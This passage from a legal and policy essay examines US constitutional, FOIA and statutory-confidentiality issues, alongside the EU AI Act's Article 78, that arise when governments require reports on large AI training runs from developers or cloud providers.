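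Relying on foreigners' lack of constitutional rights could cause legal trouble abroad. In 2015 and 2020, the EU's highest court struck down two agreements on sending Europeans' personal data to the United States, largely because of American surveillance. Allison and Triolo warned that identity checks on foreign cloud customers could give European privacy campaigners another basis for such a challenge.

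### Reports as compelled speech

The First Amendment restricts laws that make people speak as well as laws that silence them. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertisements, the government can usually require a business to state facts about what it sells if the facts are uncontroversial, the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and complying isn't too burdensome. When a law makes a company express an opinion, courts may apply strict scrutiny. Few laws pass this test, which requires them to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

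A federal appeals court applied the stricter test in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required large social media companies to report to the state's Attorney General twice a year, including on how they defined and dealt with hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court held that the requirement to report on these topics was probably unconstitutional because it made companies reveal their views on contested political questions. California agreed not to enforce that requirement in a 2025 settlement.

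Sending a report to an official instead of publishing it therefore doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, although California also planned to publish these reports. Requiring a FLOP total is much safer. Lu argues that names, payment details and training dates would meet the lenient test, while a provider's judgment that a model could help with cyberattacks might not, because it isn't purely factual. Whether a model can find flaws in software is less of a political question than what counts as hate speech, but a capability trigger would still leave a provider that has never seen the model guessing, a problem that a compute threshold avoids.

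In late 2025 xAI sued to stop California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that the company brought First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendment claims, including an argument about trade secrets.

In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He found that xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry didn't show it was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). But he wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). According to an analysis in Lawfare, he examined the law more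 closely than courts have traditionally examined regulatory disclosures.

xAI has appealed. A brief in the appeal, *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), argues that the summaries are commercial speech and that the lenient test should apply. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another brief, which argues that the public needs more information about systems whose makers control what outsiders can learn. If xAI wins, the ruling would probably threaten laws that require published explanations, such as the risk summaries under California's Senate Bill 53, more than confidential reports of a number. Banks have filed cash reports for more than fifty years, and the courts have not treated those as compelled speech that has to meet strict scrutiny.

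Lu's most ambitious argument is that forcing a provider to write decryption software would also be compelled speech. The issue arose in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to get into a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI then found another way in, so no appeals court ruled on the issue. In other cases, judges have treated published encryption code as speech. Lu reasons that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have built their cloud services around promises of privacy, and that writing decryption software would force them to contradict those promises.

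This argument is weaker than her one about searches. A programmer who publishes code to explain an idea is communicating with readers, but a company that changes how its product works may not be expressing anything. Since 1994 federal law has required phone companies to build networks that police can wiretap, and no court has struck it down as compelled speech. If the law could never force a company to write software, a provider could also refuse to write the program that counts a customer's FLOP. The customer's claim that officials need a warrant for its files is a better defense against a general duty to decrypt.

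Companies can also change their systems so that they have nothing to hand over. In 2025 Google began storing location histories on users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Cloud providers that sell confidential computing have similarly limited their own access to the data their customers process. But they can't give up records of how many chips a customer rents, because they need them for billing.

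### When a report could incriminate somebody

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from forcing people to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. In the 1960s, a federal law required anyone who accepted bets to register with the tax authorities and pay a special tax. Gambling was illegal in nearly every state, and the tax authorities gave prosecutors the list of registered gamblers. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't punish a gambler for failing to register if he invoked his Fifth Amendment right. On the same day, it ruled similarly for a man prosecuted over an unregistered sawed-off shotgun. Congress then rewrote the gun law so that prosecutors couldn't use a registration against the person who filed it for an earlier or simultaneous offense, and the Court upheld the new version in 1971.

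The gambling law in *Marchetti* targeted people whom the government already suspected of crime. Tax returns are different because the general public files them and most reveal nothing illegal. A compute threshold report is closer to a tax return, since companies can lawfully train a model with 10^26 FLOP. It would be closer to the report required in *Marchetti* if only customers who had obtained chips in violation of export controls had to file it.

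Even then, few of those reporting could refuse. The Court has held since 1906 that corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination, partly because the state creates them and can inspect how they use the powers it grants. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), it required a man to produce the records of companies he controlled even though producing them might incriminate him. An employee can still refuse to answer self-incriminating questions, but the company must then find someone else to answer for it.

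An individual who rents chips in his own name could invoke the privilege against self-incrimination if the law required him to report himself. He couldn't use it to stop the cloud provider from reporting him, because the privilege covers only what the government forces him to say or produce. A provider's report is therefore more dependable than a customer's declaration when the customer is breaking the law.

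### A government register in court

The Corporate Transparency Act's register of company owners has been the best recent test of a standing register. Small companies had to send in their owners' names, birth dates, home addresses and copies of identity documents. Several companies and business groups sued.

In March 2024 a federal judge in Alabama ruled that Congress had no power to pass the law, because merely forming a company isn't interstate commerce. His order protected only the people and groups that had sued. In December 2024 a judge in Texas blocked the law nationwide, but the Supreme Court lifted that order a month later while the case continued. A year later an appeals court reversed the Alabama ruling, holding that Congress could regulate the companies as part of the national economy. It also rejected the claim that the law, on its face, required unreasonable searches.

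The Alabama judge's objection would hardly apply to a register of cloud customers, because renting computing power is plainly commerce and much of it crosses state or national borders.

A more serious warning came in March 2025, when a federal judge in Michigan held that the Act violated the Fourth Amendment because it collected personal details from millions of law-abiding people to find a small number of criminals. The ruling is hard to reconcile with the appeals court's view of the Alabama case, but higher courts may never have to settle the disagreement because the Treasury has exempted American companies. The Michigan judge's reasoning would apply with some force to the earlier example of a register listing a million cloud customers so that officials could look for three large training runs.

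Two other rulings suggest that courts might object to a register's scale. In 2020 a federal appeals court said that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records may have violated the Fourth Amendment, though the Supreme Court had held that the numbers one suspect dialed weren't protected. A year later, in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their major donors. The state promised to keep the names confidential but had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the forms listing them online. The Court held by six votes to three that the rule collected far too much, because officials needed the names in only a few cases and could have asked those charities for them.

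The donor case rested on people's freedom to support a cause without the government knowing, so an ordinary company renting servers couldn't simply make the same argument. An advocacy group, a political campaign or a newspaper might be able to. If the provider kept the group's file instead of reporting it, the group would have much less to challenge until someone requested the file. Under *Shultz*, the duty to keep the file isn't a search, and officials would have to use a subpoena to get the group's name.

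## Keeping training-run reports confidential

An AI developer that reports a training run would depend on the government's promise to keep the report secret, and its competitors would have good reason to look for it. California made a similar promise to charities about their donor lists, then accidentally posted lists online. How well a report is protected depends largely on the statute that requires it, because the same figures get strong protection under one US law and little under another.

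### What a rival could learn

In the earlier example, the run starts in March 2027 on 25,000 H100s and uses 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the developer's first quarterly notice is due on October 15, 2026. A competitor that obtained the notice then would learn of the model a year before its release. The competitor could bring forward its own release, or sign customers to long contracts before they can compare the two companies' models.

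A rival could use the size of the run to work out its budget and guess how large the model is. The run takes about 106 million chip-hours, which would cost some $210 million at $2 an hour. Knowing the cloud provider would help a rival that wanted to reserve the same chips first. It would help a thief even more to learn whose network will hold the model's weights and when they will be worth stealing.

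Some information about training runs gets out anyway. But outside estimates are rough, and a report contains a figure the company calculated from its own plans.

Even with the figures blacked out, a report would reveal that a company has a very large training run, because only companies with such runs file one. The Commerce Department faced a similar problem with export licenses. In a 1980s case reproduced by Justia, it refused to release the names of license holders, partly because a name combined with other available information could reveal competitively significant facts.

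### Public-records requests

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone, including a competitor, can request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The Act covers only records that agencies have obtained, so a file held by a cloud provider isn't covered until officials collect a copy.

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and privileged or confidential "commercial or financial information" that an agency obtained from somebody else. The Supreme Court set the current meaning of "confidential" in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food stamps every year. Witnesses explained that grocery companies choose new sites using models of shoppers' behavior, and that these models would work much better with real sales figures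 than with estimates. The trial judge agreed that releasing the figures could do some harm, but not the "substantial competitive harm" that appeals courts had required since 1974, and ordered the department to release them.

The Supreme Court reversed the decision because the harm test appears nowhere in the statute. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether information still qualifies without that assurance, so a rule on training reports should include one.

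A FLOP total would probably pass this test before a model's release, since developers guard such figures closely. But under a 2016 amendment, agencies may withhold information only if they foresee harm to an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. Lower courts have disagreed about what that requires in Exemption 4 cases.

Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold information but doesn't require it to. The newspaper pointed out that the department could still choose to publish the sales figures if the grocers won. The grocers were protected only because the department had said it would not. The Trade Secrets Act fills much of this gap by making it a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's trade secrets, operations or confidential business data unless a law authorizes them to. Violators face up to a year in prison and lose their jobs. A company can't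 sue under the Act itself, but since *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) it has been able to ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its information.

A company can't ask for that review if it doesn't know about the request. Agencies normally have to warn whoever submitted the information. In the food-stamp case, the department decided not to appeal but alerted retailers, and a grocers' trade association then took over the case. If a cloud provider files the report, the provider is the submitter, so the warning might never reach the developer whose secrets are at stake. A law that makes providers report should require notice to the developer as well.

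### One report under four statutes

Exemption 3 protects information that another statute specifically keeps from the public. It is usually the stronger protection, because the agency doesn't have to show that a company kept the information private. But it applies only if Congress wrote a suitable confidentiality clause into the law authorizing the report.

The Commerce Department based its 2024 proposal for quarterly reports from developers on the Defense Production Act. The act's confidentiality clause, in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, protects information that the president deems confidential or that a company asks the government to treat as confidential. If a developer doesn't ask, protection depends on the president. The president can also order disclosure by determining that secrecy is contrary to the interest of the national defense.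 An official who willfully breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

Reports under Commerce's November 2026 export rule would fall under the Export Control Reform Act. The act's confidentiality clause, in the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section, covers anything the government obtains through a reporting or record-keeping requirement, and companies don't have to request confidentiality. The Secretary of Commerce can release the information if that is in the national interest. A neighboring section exempts Commerce's work under the act from the ordinary law on court review of agency decisions, which *Chrysler* relied on. A developer might therefore have no easy way to challenge the Secretary's decision to release its information.

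The Bank Secrecy Act gives reports the strongest protection from public requests. According to the U.S. Code, its reports are exempt from FOIA and from state and local open-records laws, and the clause allows no exceptions in the national interest. Since 2021, agencies haven't had to search for them. ProPublica's *31 USC 5319* shows that agencies cite the clause mainly to withhold currency transaction reports.

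Commerce's 2024 cloud proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which has no comparable confidentiality clause. A report under that rule would have depended on FOIA Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act to stay confidential, even though it could contain the same FLOP total, dates and chip type as a developer's own report.

| Statute behind the report | What it keeps from the public | Who can override it |
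|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Information the company asks to protect, or the president deems confidential | The president, for national defense |
| Export Control Reform Act | Everything obtained through a reporting requirement | The Secretary of Commerce, in the national interest |
| Bank Secrecy Act | All reports | Nobody, under the clause itself |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Nothing specific, so general FOIA and trade-secret law applies | The agency, if another law authorizes release |

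Another weakness of the Defense Production Act is that it expires unless Congress renews it. In December 2025 Congress moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A stopgap law that President Trump signed on September 3 extended the government's defense production authorities again (The Trucker, *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump*, 2026). The new date was apparently December 11, since a draft published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) used that date for neighboring programs. Congress has also been considering a longer-term bill that would change the Act's provisions on collecting information (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026).

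The president can keep demanding information for two years after the Act expires, but it is less clear whether the confidentiality clause would still protect reports already filed. A similar question arose when an older export-control law lapsed for years at a time. A newspaper and a research group argued that its confidentiality clause had lapsed too, and Commerce had to defend keeping the records secret in two appeals courts, which ruled for it in 2001 and 2003. Developers would have good reason to want a permanent confidentiality clause written for training reports.

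### Article 78 and the EU's public list

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act covers the confidentiality of the notices that developers send to the European Commission. It requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, confidential business information and source code. They may request only strictly necessary data, and must secure it and delete it once it is no longer needed. None of the three US confidentiality clauses requires deletion. The EU's founding treaties also bind its officials to secrecy after they leave their jobs. This duty specifically covers information about companies' business relations and costs, which would include the name of a developer's cloud provider and the price of a run.

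Journalists and competitors can request documents from the European Commission under a separate regulation. The Commission must refuse if releasing them would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act has no such balancing test. If a model turned out to be dangerous, someone could argue under the European rule that the public's interest in its training history outweighed the developer's interest in secrecy. The rule is reasonable for a finished model, but it may worry a developer whose model is still in training.

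The Commission must also keep its public list of models with systemic risk up to date. The list must respect trade secrets, but for confidentiality the timing of an entry matters more than its content. In the earlier example, the developer notified the Commission on March 1 and released the model on October 22, so listing the model immediately would have disclosed it more than seven months early. The Act sets no deadline for adding a model, so the Commission can wait until release. The entry would then reveal little, because outsiders such as Epoch AI already publish lists of models above the EU threshold.

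### Other agencies, Congress and foreign governments

Reports that are exempt from public requests can still be shared within government. The Bank Secrecy Act gives reports the strongest protection from the public, but it also requires the Treasury to give them to another agency, including an intelligence agency, if that agency's head asks for them and the purpose is consistent with the Act. The Export Control Reform Act requires officials to share relevant information with other agencies that enforce export controls, and allows them to share it with the rest of the government case by case.

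A reporting law could limit how agencies use the information they receive. *Confidentiality of information*, a section of the U.S. law that implements the treaty banning chemical weapons, makes companies' information available to federal agencies to enforce that law "or any other law". An AI law with the same wording could let antitrust or tax investigators use a report that a company filed for safety reasons. Some people would welcome that, but companies would probably write shorter and more guarded reports if they expected it.

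Congress usually gets access as well. Under the Export Control Reform Act, either the chair or the senior minority member of a relevant committee can demand information. The committee may not reveal what companies submitted in confidence unless the full committee decides that secrecy is contrary to the national interest. This rule would be hard to enforce against a determined member, because the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress. It protected Senator Mike Gravel when he read the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record in 1971.

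Confidentiality is harder to ensure when reports are shared with foreign governments, because it then depends on another country's secrecy laws and computer security. According to BankersOnline's *Availability of information*, Treasury can give bank reports to a foreign agency that states in writing what it wants, for what purpose, and why it needs it. A newer law in the U.S. Code, on American investment in foreign technology, is narrower. It allows sharing only with allies and partners, with the Secretary's authorization, and only as far as national security requires, under suitable confidentiality rules. Under Article 78, the EU can exchange confidential information with regulators outside the Union if they have signed an agreement guaranteeing adequate protection.

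The narrower US rule seems a better starting point for training reports. A French or Japanese regulator would often only need to know that a developer had filed a report and which model it concerned, which would reveal much less than the full document. The investment law also allows the government to publish anonymized data, but removing names from compute reports would do little to hide the companies if only three pass 10^26 FLOP in a year.

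### Insiders and hackers

Punishing someone for breaking a confidentiality clause doesn't make the leaked information secret again. In September 2020 BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the FinCEN Files, an investigation based on more than 2,100 suspicious activity reports that banks had sent to FinCEN, covering over $2 trillion in transactions. Natalie Mayflower Sours Edwards, a senior FinCEN adviser, had pleaded guilty that January to conspiring to disclose such reports to a reporter, and a judge later sentenced her to six months in prison.

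The articles showed that large banks had kept moving money for customers they had reported as suspicious, which the public had good reason to know. Strict secrecy would have hidden both the banks' conduct and the government's failure to act on the reports. An AI agency could also ignore warnings about a developer. If inspectors general (the internal watchdogs of federal agencies) and Congress had access to the reports, they could discover this without making every report public.

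The leaked reports were less than 0.02% of those that banks filed between 2011 and 2017. A leak of compute reports could be much more complete. With at most 15 companies filing quarterly notices, one person with a phone could photograph the plans of the whole American industry. But a small collection is also easier to guard. An agency could keep it on a computer with no outside connection and let perhaps ten people read it.

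Hackers have also stolen information from a regulator because it was not yet public. In 2016 they broke into EDGAR, the system that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) uses to receive company filings. Companies could submit test filings, and some of these contained real, unannounced earnings figures. In a 2019 complaint, the SEC alleged that the hackers obtained 157 earnings releases and that traders who used them made at least $4.1 million. The SEC disclosed the intrusion in September 2017, about a year after it happened.

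A notice of a planned training run stays useful to thieves for months, whereas an unpublished earnings release loses most of its value within days. Government-backed hackers would also want the notice for reasons besides profit. Commerce's 2024 proposal asked companies to start the reporting process by email, which is a poor choice because copies accumulate in mailboxes and backups. A better system would store the developer's name apart from the technical details, delete drafts and test submissions, and promptly alert developers to any break-in, since they might need to change their security before training ends.

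### When disclosure requires compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can count as property, and that the government can take it by disclosing it.

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to register its pesticides. In 1978 Congress let the agency publish much of this kind of data and use it when considering competitors' applications. The Court asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each set of data:

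| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No specific promise of confidentiality | No |
| October 22, 1972, to September 30, 1978 | Confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From October 1, 1978 | Limited protection, with terms known in advance | No |

In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto, the Supreme Court didn't treat the Trade Secrets Act as a promise to keep Monsanto's data confidential, so that Act alone gave the company no basis for compensation. The wording of a reporting statute therefore affects what the government would owe if it published a report. A developer that files under a statute with a national-defense exception knows about the exception and would struggle to claim compensation if the president used it. If Congress promised complete secrecy and later voted to publish old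 reports, the developer would be in much the same position as Monsanto was for the data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed confidentiality.

The comparison with the last period is less favorable to the government because Monsanto accepted the terms in exchange for permission to sell pesticides, whereas an AI developer doesn't need permission to train a model. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat selling raisins as a special benefit that the government could grant on condition that growers gave up property. A developer could make the same argument about training a model on rented chips. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette makers' ingredient lists. The trade-secret claim in xAI's suit against California raises a related issue about training data.

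These cases are a stronger argument against publishing reports than against requiring them, because a company's secrets stay protected if the government keeps the reports confidential. Compensation would also be a weak remedy for a developer. Monsanto could not stop the disclosure in advance and had to seek money afterwards, and a court would find it hard to put a dollar value on learning about a competitor's next model a year early.

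### When the provider is a competitor

A cloud provider may learn a customer's plans before any official does. Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent out chips and also develop AI models. Heim and colleagues note that Anthropic had partnerships with both Amazon and Google, and OpenAI with Microsoft. An Anthropic training run on Google's chips could produce a rival to Google's Gemini models.

The provider knows the number of chips, the dates and the price whether or not it has to report them. In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers can give the cloud company sensitive technical and business information that others don't have. A reporting duty would give providers more of this information. Commerce's draft would have required a customer to describe its security weaknesses to a company with a competing product. If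 providers pooled their data to detect split workloads, Amazon might also learn how much compute the same customer was using at Google.

Heim and colleagues acknowledge that regulators in the United States and Britain were already examining competition in the cloud market. They expect their scheme to have a limited effect on competition because it would cover only the largest providers and customers whose projects cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. That is a good answer to the worry that small cloud companies couldn't afford to comply, but it doesn't help with confidentiality, because customers with projects that large are the ones most likely to compete with their provider.

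The provider would also have some power over the customer. It could interpret a borderline total generously for its own researchers and strictly for a rival, or delay a check that must finish before the rival can use more chips. Applying the same rules to the provider's own use helps only if someone outside the company checks the figures.

Commerce's 2024 draft, reproduced by AGORA, offers a partial safeguard by limiting staff access on a "need-to-know" basis. A researcher on the provider's own model team would presumably have no such need. But the draft doesn't expressly forbid a provider to use the information to compete with its customer, and an executive who oversees both the cloud and model businesses might claim a need to know. The limits also wouldn't apply when providers shared "threat information" with each other, and because the draft doesn't define that term, a provider could apply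 it to quite a lot of customer data.

Phone companies often have to buy connections from competitors, so US telephone law has a stricter rule. Since 1996, a company that receives another carrier's confidential information to provide a service may use it only for that service, not for its own marketing. The EU's Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from using their business customers' private data to compete with them, but it covers a cloud service only if the European Commission has designated that service. A compute law could adopt the same ban and let customers sue over violations.

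Giving the provider less information would be safer. The provider could send officials only the customer's identity, the number of chips and the hours used, while the customer sent its plans, utilization and security details directly to the government. Officials could then compare the two reports without showing either party the other's. Heim and colleagues also hope that, with more research, confidential computing will let customers prove facts about a job without revealing their code or data. Until that works, a developer that doesn't trust its provider could have an independent auditor check its utilization records and send officials a corrected FLOP total.
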